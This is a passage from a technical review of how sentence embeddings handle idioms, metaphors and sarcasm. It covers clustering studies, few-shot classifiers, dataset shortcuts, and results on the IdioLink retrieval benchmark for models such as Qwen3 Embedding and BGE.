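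With the original passages, the topic was "very related" to the theme in 3% to 27% of cases, depending on the number of topics. The averages were 50% for paraphrases, 59% for summaries and 60% for descriptions, so paraphrasing produced most of the gain. Some of this gain may be due to Gemma, one of the four models, whose "paraphrases" were closer to summaries. GPT-4o mini stayed closer to the text, turning a "crushed bug" into a "squashed insect", and its paraphrases reached 38%.

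This suggests that plainer wording also accounts for a good part of the gain on the vaccine comments. The membership test doesn't settle whether it does, because people read the statements and not the comments they came from, and simple wording could have made their task easier too.

Hoyle and colleagues tested the statements against voting records, a check that doesn't depend on how easy the statements are to read. They used US senators' tweets to predict how often two senators would vote the same way. Predictions based on similarity between the written statements had smaller errors than those based on similarity between the tweets themselves, but only by 1.2% in one Senate session and 1.7% in the next. In one case, two tweets came out as similar because the statements reduced both to the idea that voting is important. Such general statements can create groups that are easy to label but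 not very informative.

### Literal and metaphorical uses of one word

In *Metaphorically speaking*, Hubin (2024) tested whether literal and metaphorical uses of a word form separate groups when no labels are given. Hubin collected Dutch sentences containing eight chosen words and computed the vectors of those words with BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT. On two-dimensional plots, the literal and metaphorical uses of each word occupied different areas, with some overlap.

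Clustering recovered this division only partly. Hubin used the adjusted Rand index, which measures how far two groupings agree on which pairs of items belong together and which belong apart. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. With two groups, k-means averaged 0.366 over the eight words. Choosing the best of five algorithms for each word, which required the labels, raised the average only to 0.410.

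The groups often followed the form of the word or the syntax around it. Clustering worked well when these features happened to coincide with metaphorical use. Allowing a few more groups often made each one purer, perhaps because the algorithm could split by form first and then by meaning.

The plots and the clusters are compatible. A labelled plot lets a reader see a boundary between literal and metaphorical uses, but k-means has to find it from distances alone. If singular and plural forms are further apart than literal and metaphorical uses, k-means with two clusters will separate singulars from plurals. The vectors can still contain the metaphorical distinction, as in the example where it had too little weight.

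Li, Guerin and Lin (2024), in *Finding Challenging Metaphors that Confuse Pretrained Language Models*, use similar failures to find metaphors that a model is likely to misunderstand. They first trained RoBERTa contrastively to bring together uses of a word in the same dictionary sense and separate different senses. The training excluded metaphorical senses. For each use of a word, they then calculated

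$$\varphi = \frac{s}{k}$$

where $k$ is the number of examples with the same sense and $s$ is how many of the $k$ nearest neighbours share that sense. One use of "act" shared its sense with only 1 of its 19 nearest neighbours, while another shared it with 18. The researchers counted a metaphor as hard if $\varphi$ was below 0.8, and found hard examples for 110 metaphorical senses of 82 words.

Google Translate was 18 points less accurate on these hard metaphors than on literal uses, and DeepL was 16 points less accurate. On a random sample of ordinary metaphors, the accuracy of several language systems had differed by only 1 to 3 points from their accuracy on literal uses. In one error, a Chinese translation of a sentence about habits that "eat up" a country's resources used the verb for eating food.

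The method needs a dictionary sense for every example, so it isn't strictly clustering without labels. A low $\varphi$ may also reflect a sense's rarity rather than its difficulty. If neighbours were random, a sense that made up 5% of a word's uses would have a $\varphi$ of about 0.05, compared with 0.5 for a sense that made up half. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because $\varphi$ often varied widely between uses of the same sense, sometimes from 0 to 0.8. Li and colleagues couldn't tell what made some contexts harder than others.

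Both studies group vectors of single words, not sentence embeddings, and compare uses of the same word. Words and topics would vary much more in a collection of whole sentences, so a split between literal and metaphorical use would probably be harder to find.

### Grouping metaphors by their underlying idea

In *Discovering Conceptual Metaphors Across Topics and Media Types*, Leto, Das and colleagues (2026) aimed to group different wordings of the same metaphor. For example, a tweet that describes immigrants as "pouring over our borders" and one that asks how to "stem this tide" both present immigration as a flood. The researchers extracted metaphors from about 1,600 tweets on immigration and embedded them with a small Sentence-BERT model.

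Clustering the original sentences produced groups based mostly on topic, such as one criticising judges and another mentioning women in various contexts. The researchers then had a language model write what each metaphor implies about the problem, its cause, who is to blame and what should happen. Clustering these interpretations produced more consistent groups, but they still mixed different metaphors, since an interpretation can state a metaphor's conclusion without keeping the image that led to it. One group contained "burden", "flood" and "ruined", all describing the supposed cost of immigration.

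To restore that information, a language model also labelled what each metaphor was about and whether its image involved force, motion or balance. The algorithm then assigned the vector $x_i$ to the group $h$ with the smallest value of

$$\|x_i - \mu_h\|^2 + w\,n_{ih}$$

where $n_{ih}$ counts the metaphors in that group whose labels conflict with those of metaphor $i$, and $w$ sets the size of the penalty. This version found groups for immigration as a natural disaster and for immigrants as parasites, both of which scholars had already documented.

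The evidence that it works better is mixed. Leto and colleagues preferred it after reading the most important groups from each version. But when the groups were used to predict the political leaning of tweets, it had an F1 of 54.5, compared with 56.3 for the original sentences and 57.5 for the interpretations alone. In another test, annotators correctly picked the outsider among three interpretations 82% of the time for immigration, 74% for news articles on abortion and 61% for articles on gun control. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Like the people who judged the vaccine groups, these annotators read only text written by a model.

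Researchers sometimes merge related clusters by hand when the algorithm separates them. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), people gave metaphors for AI, and the research team clustered them with the same embedding model as in the vaccine study. The algorithm put "stringing together ideas" and "a chef combining ingredients" in different clusters. The team merged them under the label "synthesizer", an idea both metaphors express without naming it.

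### Groups made by models and by people

Embedding models can outperform people when the categories are topical. On two clustering tasks in *HUME* (2025), human annotators scored 49.2% and 68.8%, while the best models scored 84.6% and 100%. The human scores partly reflect unclear categories. In one set of scientific papers from overlapping fields, the annotators' groupings agreed no better than chance.

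Models do worse when the grouping depends on how professionals read the texts. In *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026) asked experts to arrange policy statements on a flat surface, 20 at a time, with similar statements close together. Six experts worked on Danish statements about welfare and responsible AI, and six others on English descriptions of US government AI projects. The researchers then tested whether 32 embedding models agreed with the experts about which of two statements was closer to a third.

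On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the experts' agreement with one another was about 0.65 on the responsible AI statements. The best model's agreement with the experts was 0.27 lower. The gap was 0.18 for welfare and 0.16 for the English descriptions.

The best model's errors reflected similarities in wording and topic. Experts placed a complaint about central regulation near "It takes too long to revise the Budget Law" because they saw both as problems with the same institutions. The model placed the complaint closer to a statement about social inequality. Most of the embedding models still did better than the lexical baselines, so they were doing more than matching words.

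The experts saw each statement among 19 others, while a model gives it the same vector every time, but this difference explains only part of the gap. The researchers combined the experts' arrangements into one fixed position per statement, and these positions agreed with the individual experts much better than any model did. A single vector per statement could therefore represent the experts' view better than current embeddings do.

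When the researchers turned the Danish arrangements into clusters, agreement between pairs of experts had an adjusted Rand index of only 0.33. This was higher than any model's agreement with the experts, though the difference was not always significant. The statements are mostly literal. Five of the six Danish experts worked at the same think tank, which may have made their readings unusually consistent.

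Few studies have directly compared embedding clusters with expert readings of figurative, humorous or literary texts. Lucy and colleagues made a similar comparison with their topic model. A social psychologist and four students coded 1,645 passages from books taught in American schools, and found 198 that discuss race and 401 that only mention it. When topics were built from a language model's summaries, the main topic about race was 3.1 times as prominent in the passages that discuss race as in those that only mention it. The ratio was 2.1 when topics were built from the original passages.

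The summaries also introduced errors. One omitted a racist stereotype that the passage described, so the topic model couldn't find it. Another mentioned a character's Iranian background, which is correct for the book but doesn't appear in the passage. The language model apparently added it from what it had learned about the book in training.

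## Few-shot classification: what a handful of labelled examples can recover

A clustering algorithm splits texts along the largest differences between their vectors. A few-shot classifier can use a much smaller difference, because the labelled examples show which one matters. But the examples also differ in other ways, and the classifier may learn one of those differences by mistake.

### Two ways to use the examples

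The simpler method leaves the embedding model unchanged and trains a small classifier on its vectors. The usual choice is logistic regression, which calculates

$$P(\text{literal} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

where $x$ is the text's vector, $w$ holds one weight per position and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the examples get the right labels. In the earlier example with four points, the first coordinate is 10 for medicine and −10 for farming, and the second is 1 for literal use and −1 for figurative use. With weights of 0 and 5, the classifier ignores the topic, which dominates cosine similarity in this example, and gives every literal text a probability of 0.993 and every figurative text 0.007.

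Sometimes correcting the similarity scores is enough, and no labelled examples are needed. In *Taken by Surprise*, Bachlechner, Martone and Schillo (2023) sorted film reviews by whether their vectors were closer to "this matter is positive" or "this matter is negative". One phrase may be closer to nearly all reviews, whatever the reviewer's opinion. The researchers therefore compared each score with that phrase's average over all the reviews and adjusted for the spread. If "positive" averages 0.80 and "negative" averages 0.76, a review scoring 0.79 for "positive" and 0.78 for "negative" now counts as negative. This correction raised one model's accuracy from 63.9% to 83.9%, so its vectors already contained the reviewers' opinions. Two other models gained less than 2 points.

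The second method changes the embedding model itself. Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts*, introduced the best-known version, SetFit, which has two steps:

1. It forms pairs from the labelled texts and trains the embedding model to give pairs with the same label a cosine of 1 and pairs with different labels a cosine of 0.
2. It embeds the labelled texts again with the changed model and trains a logistic regression on the new vectors.

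Pairing the texts yields more training data from a small dataset. Eight examples for each of two labels give 16 texts but 120 different pairs. With eight examples per label, SetFit averaged 62.3 over five datasets, compared with 43.0 for ordinary fine-tuning of a model three times as large. With 64 per label, SetFit averaged 75.3 and ordinary fine-tuning 69.7.

The results varied widely between tasks. With eight examples per label, SetFit scored 88.5 on telling positive from negative product reviews, close to the 92.4 that ordinary fine-tuning reached with all the training data. On sorting tweets by six emotions, the corresponding scores were 48.8 and 92.6. The choice of examples also mattered. On recognising statements about things that did not happen, such as "They are much bigger than I thought they would be," SetFit averaged 40.3, with a standard deviation of 11.8 over ten random sets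 of examples. None of the test sets was specifically about figurative language.

### How a few examples mislead

Suppose the only labelled examples are a literal medical text, (10, 1), and a figurative farming text, (−10, −1). The direction from the figurative example to the literal one is

$$(10,\,1) - (-10,\,-1) = (20,\,2)$$

A classifier that picks the nearer example labels a new text literal if the text's dot product with this direction is positive. A literal farming text, (−10, 1), has a dot product of −200 + 2 = −198, so the classifier labels it figurative. It also labels a figurative medical text literal. It labels both training examples correctly, but it has learned to separate texts by topic.

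Balancing the topics fixes this. With one medical and one farming text under each label, the averages are (0, 1) for literal texts and (0, −1) for figurative ones. The direction between them is (0, 2), and the classifier labels all four kinds of text correctly.

In this example, a method that compares averages needs exactly the same mix of medical and farming texts under both labels. Suppose there are eight examples per label, with five medical texts among the literal ones and four among the figurative ones. The averages are then (2.5, 1) and (0, −1), and a literal farming text is again closer to the figurative average. If someone draws the examples at random from equal numbers of medical and farming texts, both labels get the same number of medical texts only about 20% of the time.

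Logistic regression is less sensitive to this. Once both topics appear under both labels, any straight line that separates the examples correctly also separates all four kinds of text. But real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and with 768, a linear classifier can almost always fit 16 examples perfectly, even with random labels. A perfect fit therefore doesn't show that the classifier has found the right difference.

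SetFit has the same weakness, because its pairs come from the same texts. If all the literal examples are medical, every literal pair also shares a topic, and training may make the embeddings reflect topic more strongly instead of literalness. Choosing examples in matched pairs, such as a literal and a figurative text about the same illness, is safer, but it controls only for the properties someone thought to match.

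There is evidence that real classifiers rely on topic in this way. In *Topic Aware Probing*, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2024) averaged the token vectors of BERT and RoBERTa for 2,566 sentences containing phrases such as "blow the whistle". They grouped the sentences by topic and trained a small neural network on one topic to recognise idiomatic use. They then tested it on new sentences from the same topic and from others. Much worse performance on the other topics would show that the network depended on topic. They concluded that the models' ability to recognise idiomatic use depends mainly on topic, although the vectors also contain other information.

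*Shapley Idioms* (Nedumpozhimana, Klubička and Kelleher, 2022) found that properties of the idioms themselves also helped a classifier generalise. Topic is often a legitimate clue, but it becomes a problem when the classifier is used on texts about other subjects.

### One example of each idiom

SemEval-2022 Task 2 included a classification test, Subtask A, alongside the similarity test described in the section on idioms. A system classifies a phrase such as "old hat" as idiomatic or non-idiomatic in a given sentence. In one setting, the training data consists of 4,491 sentences containing phrases other than those tested. The other setting adds at most one idiomatic and one non-idiomatic example of each tested phrase, so it is few-shot for each of those phrases even though the full training set has thousands of sentences.

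The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, over English, Portuguese and Galician.

| System | No examples of the tested phrases | At most one example of each use |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Team "clay" | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Team HIT | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Team "kpfriends" | 0.65 | 0.93 |

The best score was 0.89 without examples and 0.94 with them. A single example of each use seems to have helped the baseline a lot, but it barely helped the system from the team "clay", which already handled new phrases well.

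The baseline may also have improved because Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues changed its input between the two settings. Without examples, it received the target sentence and the sentences on either side. With examples, it received only the target sentence, followed by the phrase in question.

*AStitchInLanguageModels*, an earlier paper by the same group (Tayyar Madabushi, Gow-Smith and colleagues, 2021), separates the two effects in tests of XLNet on English sentences. When the input named the phrase, adding examples to the training data raised the score from 0.83 to 0.87. When the training data already included those examples, naming the phrase raised the score from 0.75 to 0.87. Naming the phrase helped more than adding examples on that data, so the new input format may explain much of the baseline's gain in 2022.

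The baseline and most leading systems also fine-tuned whole language models. The results show what such models can learn about idioms, but they don't test what a small classifier can find in fixed sentence vectors.

### Getting the label without reading the sentence

Boisson, Espinosa-Anke and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Construction Artifacts in Metaphor Identification Datasets*, tested how much of the input a model needs to get the labels right. They fine-tuned BERT on three versions of the English sentences from the 2021 paper: the whole sentence with the phrase marked, the phrase alone, and the sentence with the phrase hidden. The scores are macro F1 times 100.

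| Training examples of the tested phrases | Whole sentence | Phrase alone | Phrase hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 77.6 | 64.4 |
| At most one of each use | 88.2 | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| Up to four of each meaning | 94.7 | 89.1 | 71.7 |

With at most one example of each use, the model scored only 2 points lower when it was given the phrase without the sentence. A phrase on its own can't show whether a particular use is literal, so the model must have learned which label each phrase usually has.

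The 2022 data may allow the same shortcut. Its extra training set has 349 sentences for 250 phrases, with at most two per phrase, so about 150 phrases have an example of only one use. If the test sentences also use such a phrase in only that way, a model can classify them all correctly by repeating the training label.

Models can also use capital letters as a shortcut. The organisers counted proper names, such as a restaurant called the Gold Mine, as non-idiomatic. HIT put markers around each phrase unless it was capitalised, so a missing marker signalled a name. Another team, NER4ID, found that recognising names greatly improved its results. Both methods follow the task's rules, but a model can recognise a restaurant's name without understanding that "gold mine" can mean a source of wealth.

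In *Sample Efficient Approaches for Idiomaticity Detection*, Phelps, Fan and colleagues (2022) tested models on phrases that had no training examples, so the models couldn't memorise the phrases' labels. They also varied the amount of training data. Their method adds a statement such as "old hat is literal" to the sentence and trains multilingual BERT to fill in "yes" or "no". It also uses 3,000 unlabelled sentences.

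| Labelled sentences | English | All three languages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| All 4,491 (SemEval baseline) | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Random guessing would score about 0.5, so ten examples taught the model almost nothing that carried over to new idioms. A thousand examples were enough to match the baseline.

### Metaphor and sarcasm with few labels

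Schuster and Markert (2023), in *Nut-cracking Sledgehammers*, tested how well metaphor detection transfers between English, German and Polish. The task is to decide whether an adjective-noun pair is metaphorical, like "broken home", or literal, like "wet towel". They trained small networks on static word vectors for 1,173 pairs in one language and tested them in another. Accuracy averaged 60.3%, compared with 79% to 87% for networks trained and tested in the same language.

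With 25 added pairs from the tested language, the small networks did better on average than two multilingual language models without such pairs, which had scored about 62%. With 100, they outperformed a 2023 version of ChatGPT that had instructions for identifying metaphors and scored 66.1%. Adding 200 pairs gave more than half the gain from adding all 1,173. But these networks already had a full training set in another language, so the extra pairs may have adapted an existing classifier more than they taught it what a metaphor is.

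Schneider, Sickert and colleagues had no labelled metaphors when they started the work in *Metaphor Detection for Low Resource Languages*, which studied Middle High German, spoken from about 1050 to 1350. They trained a network to place the two words of a metaphorical pair far apart. For the first version, they treated word pairs found in real texts as literal and random pairs as metaphors. In each later round, they labelled the 100 pairs the network ranked as most metaphorical, the 50 it ranked lowest and 50 random ones, then trained it further. They repeated the experiment on German plays. The table shows how many of the top 100 pairs from separate test texts were metaphors.

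| Rounds of labelling | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle High German | 22 | 61 | 25 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 66 |
| German plays | 26 | 60 | 71 | 46 | 73 | 95 | 60 |
| Plays by Schiller | 32 | 44 | 53 | 55 | 62 | 70 | 77 |

The first 200 labels almost tripled the number of metaphors found in Middle High German, but the next round of labelling undid nearly all of that gain. Only the results for Schiller improved steadily, perhaps because a single author's plays are more uniform. A good result after one round could be partly luck.

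Both studies used single-word vectors. Few-shot tests of metaphor, irony or sarcasm with fixed vectors from current sentence embedding models seem to be rare, so it is unclear how far these results apply to those models.

*Sarcasm Detection on Reddit Using Classical Machine Learning and Feature Engineering* (2025) provides a lexical baseline for sarcasm. Using weighted word counts and simple features of style, it reports an F1 of about 0.57 for sarcastic comments. Half of the comments were sarcastic, so a program that called every comment sarcastic would do better, with an F1 of 0.67. The classifiers saw only the reply, not the comment it answered, so the limit described for "Nice work" applies here too. A few-shot test on such data would need to report accuracy as well as F1, and to compare inputs with and without the earlier comment.

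### Datasets that give the answer away

Boisson and colleagues found the opposite shortcut in several metaphor datasets, where a model could often label an expression correctly without being given it. The table again gives macro F1 times 100 for fine-tuned BERT, this time with random training and test sets.

| Dataset | Full input | Expression alone | Expression hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| TroFi (verbs in news text) | 88.3 | 70.2 | 84.3 |
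| Sentences written for psychology experiments (nouns) | 87.4 | 41.2 | 85.8 |
| English adjective-noun pairs | 89.2 | 59.0 | 79.0 |
| VUA, resampled by Boisson and colleagues | 85.4 | 63.3 | 75.9 |

The missing word in "The latest developments move us closer to a ___ age" could be "dark", which would be metaphorical, or "new", which would not. A model that can usually tell whether the missing word is metaphorical must be using regularities in how people chose or wrote the sentences. The TroFi result fits the earlier probing study, in which an untrained network did almost as well as BERT on that dataset.

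The psychology sentences use each expression twice, once literally and once metaphorically. The model scored below chance when given only the expression, probably because it repeated the label of the other sentence in the pair. The encoders seem to have done the same on the sarcasm task.

Schuster and Markert's English data comes from the adjective-noun pairs. With the adjective hidden, the model still scored 79.0 from the noun alone. Schuster and Markert found that the nouns in the metaphorical English and Polish pairs were more abstract than those in the literal pairs. A classifier could therefore do well by labelling a pair as metaphorical whenever its noun is abstract. The German pairs lack this pattern, which may be why transfer to and from German often worked badly.

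The English dataset also leaves out pairs that can be either literal or metaphorical, so a classifier never has to use context to choose between two readings. *Learning Outside the Box* (2019) uses one such pair, "drowning students", to show why context matters, since the students may be physically drowning or have too much homework.

For the last row of the table, Boisson and colleagues took sentences from a corpus in which annotators had judged every word. Where possible, they chose literal examples of expressions that also appeared as metaphors. Hiding the expression then lowered the score by almost 10 points, and hiding the rest of the sentence lowered it by 22. Although the shortcuts remained, hiding the expression had a larger effect here than for TroFi (4 points) or the psychology sentences (less than 2).

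These experiments used full training sets, so they don't show how quickly a few-shot classifier would learn the same shortcuts. A test on such data should still include versions with the expression alone and with the expression hidden. If a classifier scores as well on either version as on the full text, its score isn't evidence that it can distinguish how the expression is used.

### Detecting a figure of speech and knowing its meaning

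Like the earlier probes, a classifier that detects idioms doesn't identify their meanings. Even a perfect one would give the idioms "guinea pig" and "gravy train" the same label. Phelps and colleagues suggest that language models can use related information to infer that a phrase is idiomatic, even if they represent idioms poorly.

The 2021 paper also has a test that comes closer to interpretation, in which a model receives a sentence and one possible meaning of its phrase, then decides whether that meaning is correct. In English, XLNet had a macro F1 of 0.88 for phrases missing from its training data, and 0.93 with at most one example of each use. When a BERT-based model without idiom training embedded the sentences and their paraphrases separately, its similarity scores had a correlation of only 0.22 with the targets. The two measures are on different scales and, more importantly, the tasks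 differ, because XLNet could compare the sentence directly with a meaning that someone had already written out.

Some of XLNet's success may come from the wording of the options. The experts wrote natural paraphrases for idiomatic meanings, such as "nocturnal person" for "night owl", but for the literal meaning they changed the phrase only slightly, to "night hooter". A model could learn to reject strange expressions without considering the sentence. Training it on the paraphrases alone would show how well it can do without the sentence.

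A few-shot test of whether fixed sentence vectors capture figurative meaning could train a classifier on literal examples and test it on figurative ones. The labels might be "slow" and "dishonest", with training examples such as "He takes weeks to reply" and "He lied about the costs". The classifier would then label new sentences such as "He drags his feet" and "He has sticky fingers". Both labels are criticisms, so tone wouldn't distinguish them, and neither idiom mentions speed or honesty. If the classifier succeeded on many such idioms and a lexical baseline failed, the vectors would have to contain some of the idioms' meaning.

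## Whether larger models, more context or written interpretation close the gap

IdioLink, the retrieval test by Golan Hashiloni and colleagues, is one of the few tests of figurative language that include current embedding models. It covers 24 models, from 100 million to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen3 Embedding, and tests several remedies on the same data.

### A search test for idioms

The researchers chose 107 English idioms that people also use literally. For each idiom and each of ten subjects, such as politics, medicine and food, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote ten documents of one or two sentences:

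- four literal documents, which use the phrase in its literal sense;
- two idiomatic documents, which use it figuratively;
- two simplifications, which copy the idiomatic documents but replace the phrase with a plain explanation;
- two "sense" documents, which express the idiom's meaning in a new text without the phrase.

That makes 100 documents per idiom and 10,700 in all. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the 2,140 queries, one literal and one idiomatic for each idiom on each subject. A literal query should retrieve the 40 literal documents for its idiom, and an idiomatic query should retrieve the other 60. The scores below are R-Precision times 100, so a search that ranks all the right documents first scores 100.

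People checked every text for 13 of the idioms. For the other 94, GPT-4o mini flagged texts that might be faulty, and people corrected or replaced the 316 that were. The texts are still synthetic, and real documents are longer and messier.

With ordinary sentence embeddings, the 24 models averaged only 20.5. The best, a BGE model with 9 billion parameters, scored 37.5.

### What a phrase matcher would score

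A program that ignores meaning and looks only for the phrase provides a useful yardstick. For each idiom, 60 documents contain the phrase, of which 40 are literal and 20 idiomatic. Suppose the program puts these 60 first, in random order. For an idiomatic query, the top 60 results are exactly these documents, and 20 of them are right. For a literal query, the top 40 are a random selection from the 60, and two thirds of them should be right. With equal numbers of both kinds of query, the expected score is

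$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{20}{60} + \frac{40}{60}\right) = \frac{1}{2}$$

or 50 on the scale used here. Golan Hashiloni and colleagues ran almost this program when they gave BM25, the word-matching baseline, only the phrase as its query. It scored 49.2. When they gave it the full query sentence, it scored 36.0. No model with ordinary sentence embeddings came close to the phrase-only version, and only the BGE model beat the full-sentence version.

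Golan Hashiloni and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shared words and similar topics. Relying on words should produce very different scores from relying on topics. A model that relied on the phrase itself would score about 50. A model that ranked documents by subject, and used the phrase only to order documents on the same subject, would average about 7. The 75 test idioms have 750 documents on each subject, and six of these contain the query's phrase, four literally and two idiomatically. With the second model, a literal query would therefore retrieve 4 of its 40 documents. An idiomatic query would retrieve 2 of its 60, plus about 0.3 more by chance among the remaining places.

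The models' average of 20.5 is closer to 7 than to 50, so the subject and other words in the sentence probably mislead the models more than the idiom's wording does. The BM25 results support this, because adding the rest of the query sentence lowered the score by 13 points. But other mistakes could produce a score of about 20. A direct test would count how many of the wrong results share the query's subject and how many share its phrase.

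The surrounding words do help at the top of the list. On nDCG@10, which considers only the first ten results, BM25 scored 59.1 with the full sentence and 49.9 with the phrase alone. The surrounding words often show whether a phrase is literal, as "lake" does for "broke the ice". BGE, the best ordinary embedding model, scored 58.9 on this measure, no better than BM25's word matching.

### Size within a model family

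Models from the same family share much of their design and training, so comparing them best isolates the effect of size. The table gives R-Precision for three families, and the text below explains the remedies in the last three columns.

| Model | Parameters | Ordinary embedding | Instruction | Phrase vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | 0.6 billion | 15.7 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 31.7 |
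| Qwen3 Embedding | 4 billion | 20.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 8 billion | 25.1 | 31.8 | 31.6 | 49.5 |
| GTE-Qwen2 | 1.5 billion | 16.4 | 48.0 | 21.4 | 50.4 |
| GTE-Qwen2 | 7 billion | 2.9 | 36.4 | 6.0 | 40.1 |
| InstructOR | 0.3 billion | 19.8 | 21.3 | 53.0 | 47.5 |
| InstructOR | 1.5 billion | 23.6 | 31.8 | 56.0 | 59.1 |
| Average of all 24 models | | 20.5 | 31.1 | 32.7 | 42.5 |

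Larger Qwen3 and InstructOR models generally did better, but the larger GTE-Qwen2 model did worse than the smaller one in every column. Its score without an instruction was 2.9, so low that it seems barely to work as a search tool that way. With an instruction, it still scored more than 11 points below the smaller model.

Where larger size helped, the gains were also modest. Going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised the ordinary Qwen3 score by 9.4 points, while adding an instruction to the smallest model raised that model's score by 10.2. Ordinary scores ranged from 2.9 to 34.6 among the five models with 7 billion parameters, so differences in training must matter a great deal. These differences may also explain part of the lead that LLM-based models had over encoders in Sun and colleagues' tests.

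### Telling the model what to look for

An instruction-following embedding model processes the instruction and the query as one text, so attention lets the instruction change the query vector, but the document vectors stay the same.

Changing only the query can still change the ranking a lot. In the earlier example with medical and farming texts, the first coordinate is topic (10 or −10) and the second is literal or figurative use (1 or −1). A figurative medical query at (10, −1) is much closer to the literal medical text than to the figurative farming text. If an instruction to match figurative use moves the query to (0, −1), its cosines with those two texts become −0.10 and 0.10, and both figurative texts rank first.

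For this to work, the instruction has to remove nearly all of the topic from the query. With the query at $(a, -1)$, the figurative farming text ranks above the literal medical one only if $a$ is below 0.1. An instruction can therefore bring out a distinction that has too little weight in the document vectors, provided the vectors encode it at all.

In IdioLink, models receive an instruction to find documents that express the same meaning, based on whether the query uses a given phrase literally or idiomatically. The instruction includes the phrase but not which use is correct. Golan Hashiloni and colleagues report an average gain of 11.2 points, although the individual models' scores average out to a gain of 10.5.

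Part of this gain may come from repeating the phrase, which gives it more weight in the query's vector. The five models that weren't trained with instructions still gained 5.6 points on average, compared with 11.8 for the other 19. A version of the instruction that didn't name the phrase would show how much the models gain from following the instruction.

Phrase vectors, pooled only from the idiom's tokens, address dilution more directly. They raised scores by 12.1 points on average, and by 22.0 points when combined with the instruction. But the BGE model that had scored highest with ordinary embeddings fell from 37.5 to 12.7. This may be because the query vector is now an average of token vectors, while the document vectors still come from the model's usual pooling method. However, the Qwen3 models have a similar mismatch, since they normally use an end marker instead of an average, and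 they all improved.

Both remedies identify the phrase that matters, so the fair comparison is with BM25 given only that phrase. Golan Hashiloni and colleagues write that models with phrase vectors "consistently surpass BM25". With both remedies, 19 of the 24 models beat BM25's full-sentence score of 36.0, but only seven beat its phrase-only score of 49.2.

The best score, 59.1, is also below the 67 that a system would get if it perfectly separated literal from idiomatic uses of a phrase but never found a paraphrase. Such a system would score 100 on literal queries and 33 on idiomatic ones. R-Precision doesn't show whether the models that beat BM25 did so by recognising how the phrase was used or by finding paraphrases.

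In an ordinary search, nobody marks the idiom. A separate program could find it first, but the result would then depend on that program too. The stored documents, which IdioLink embeds whole, have the same problem.

### Training on a few idioms

Fine-tuning helped even though the test included none of the idioms used in training. Golan Hashiloni and colleagues trained five models on 440 queries about 22 idioms. For the contrastive loss, they paired each query with one matching document, two documents for the same idiom in its other use, and three for other idioms.

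| Model | Ordinary embedding, before | Ordinary embedding, after | Phrase vector, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 18.3 | 42.1 | 51.8 |
| E5-base | 20.0 | 55.4 | 58.6 |
| BGE-M3 | 22.5 | 51.4 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3 Embedding, 0.6 billion | 15.7 | 46.0 | 51.3 |
| Drama, 1 billion | 19.7 | 50.3 | 60.7 |

E5-base is a small encoder with 110 million parameters. After training, its ordinary embeddings beat those of all 24 untrained models, even when those models received an instruction. Training with instructions gave lower scores than training without them, and phrase vectors usually worked best when the researchers used them only for testing.

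Training on 22 other idioms can't have taught the models what the test idioms mean, so it must have changed how they used information they already had. But most of the gain could come from learning that the phrase matters and the subject doesn't, which would be enough for a score of about 50. Only the gain above that requires anything more. The same language model also wrote the training and test documents to the same plan, so the embedding models may have learned patterns in its writing.

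The researchers didn't measure whether this training made the models worse at ordinary similarity, as similar training did in Deng's experiment.

*IdiomX* (Sharara and Abi Akl, 2026) tested how well a multilingual E5 model could find the right English idiom for an Arabic sentence. The model ranked the right idiom first 19.1% of the time before training and 57.8% afterwards. The test sentences were new, but their idioms could also appear in the training data, so the model may have learned many of those idioms one by one. The IdioLink result is better evidence of a general skill.

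### Adding the surrounding document

Search systems usually cut a long document into passages and embed each one separately, so a passage that begins "This is wrong" loses what "this" refers to. In late chunking, the model processes the whole document first, so attention can connect "this" with the sentence before it. The program then averages the token vectors of each passage. The phrase vectors in IdioLink apply the same idea to a single phrase.

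Contextual document embedding models receive information about other documents in the collection as well as the text to be embedded. In a collection of comments on a vaccine, nearly every text has the same topic, so the model can give that topic less weight and emphasise what distinguishes one comment from another.

These methods can help only if the missing context exists in writing and the system has it. "I have an early train tomorrow" can be a refusal when it answers an invitation, and that invitation may be in the same document. But if "Nice work" is ironic because someone has just dropped a tray, the document often won't mention the tray. Extra text can also move a vector in the wrong direction, as the contrastive hints did in Sun and colleagues' tests. IdioLink can't show whether a surrounding document helps with idioms, because its documents are only one or two sentences long.

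### Writing out the meaning before embedding

Another remedy is to have a language model write an interpretation of a text and then embed the two together. If $x$ is the text, $r$ is the interpretation and $\oplus$ joins them, the new vector is $\mathrm{Emb}(x \oplus r)$.

The guinea pig calculation shows why this can work even with plain word averaging. The original sentence has 12 words, and its wrong paraphrase, with "pig", scored 0.96 against 0.83 for the right one, with "test subject". If a language model adds the words "test subject" to the original, that text has 14 words. It now shares all 12 words of the right paraphrase and all 11 words of the wrong one:

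$$\frac{12}{\sqrt{14}\,\sqrt{12}} \approx 0.93 \qquad\qquad \frac{11}{\sqrt{14}\,\sqrt{11}} \approx 0.89$$

The right paraphrase is now closer. The language model has already put the idiom's meaning into ordinary words, so the embedding model doesn't have to interpret the idiom. Hoyle and colleagues used a version of this method to cluster the vaccine comments.

Recent systems combine the two steps. *Think Then Embed* (2025) uses one model to write a reasoning text and another to embed the input together with that text, for images as well as words. *Large Reasoning Embedding Models* (2025) describes a model that writes its reasoning about a search query and then produces the query's vector. During training, the model writes several versions of the reasoning for each query and receives a higher reward when the resulting vector ranks the right item higher.

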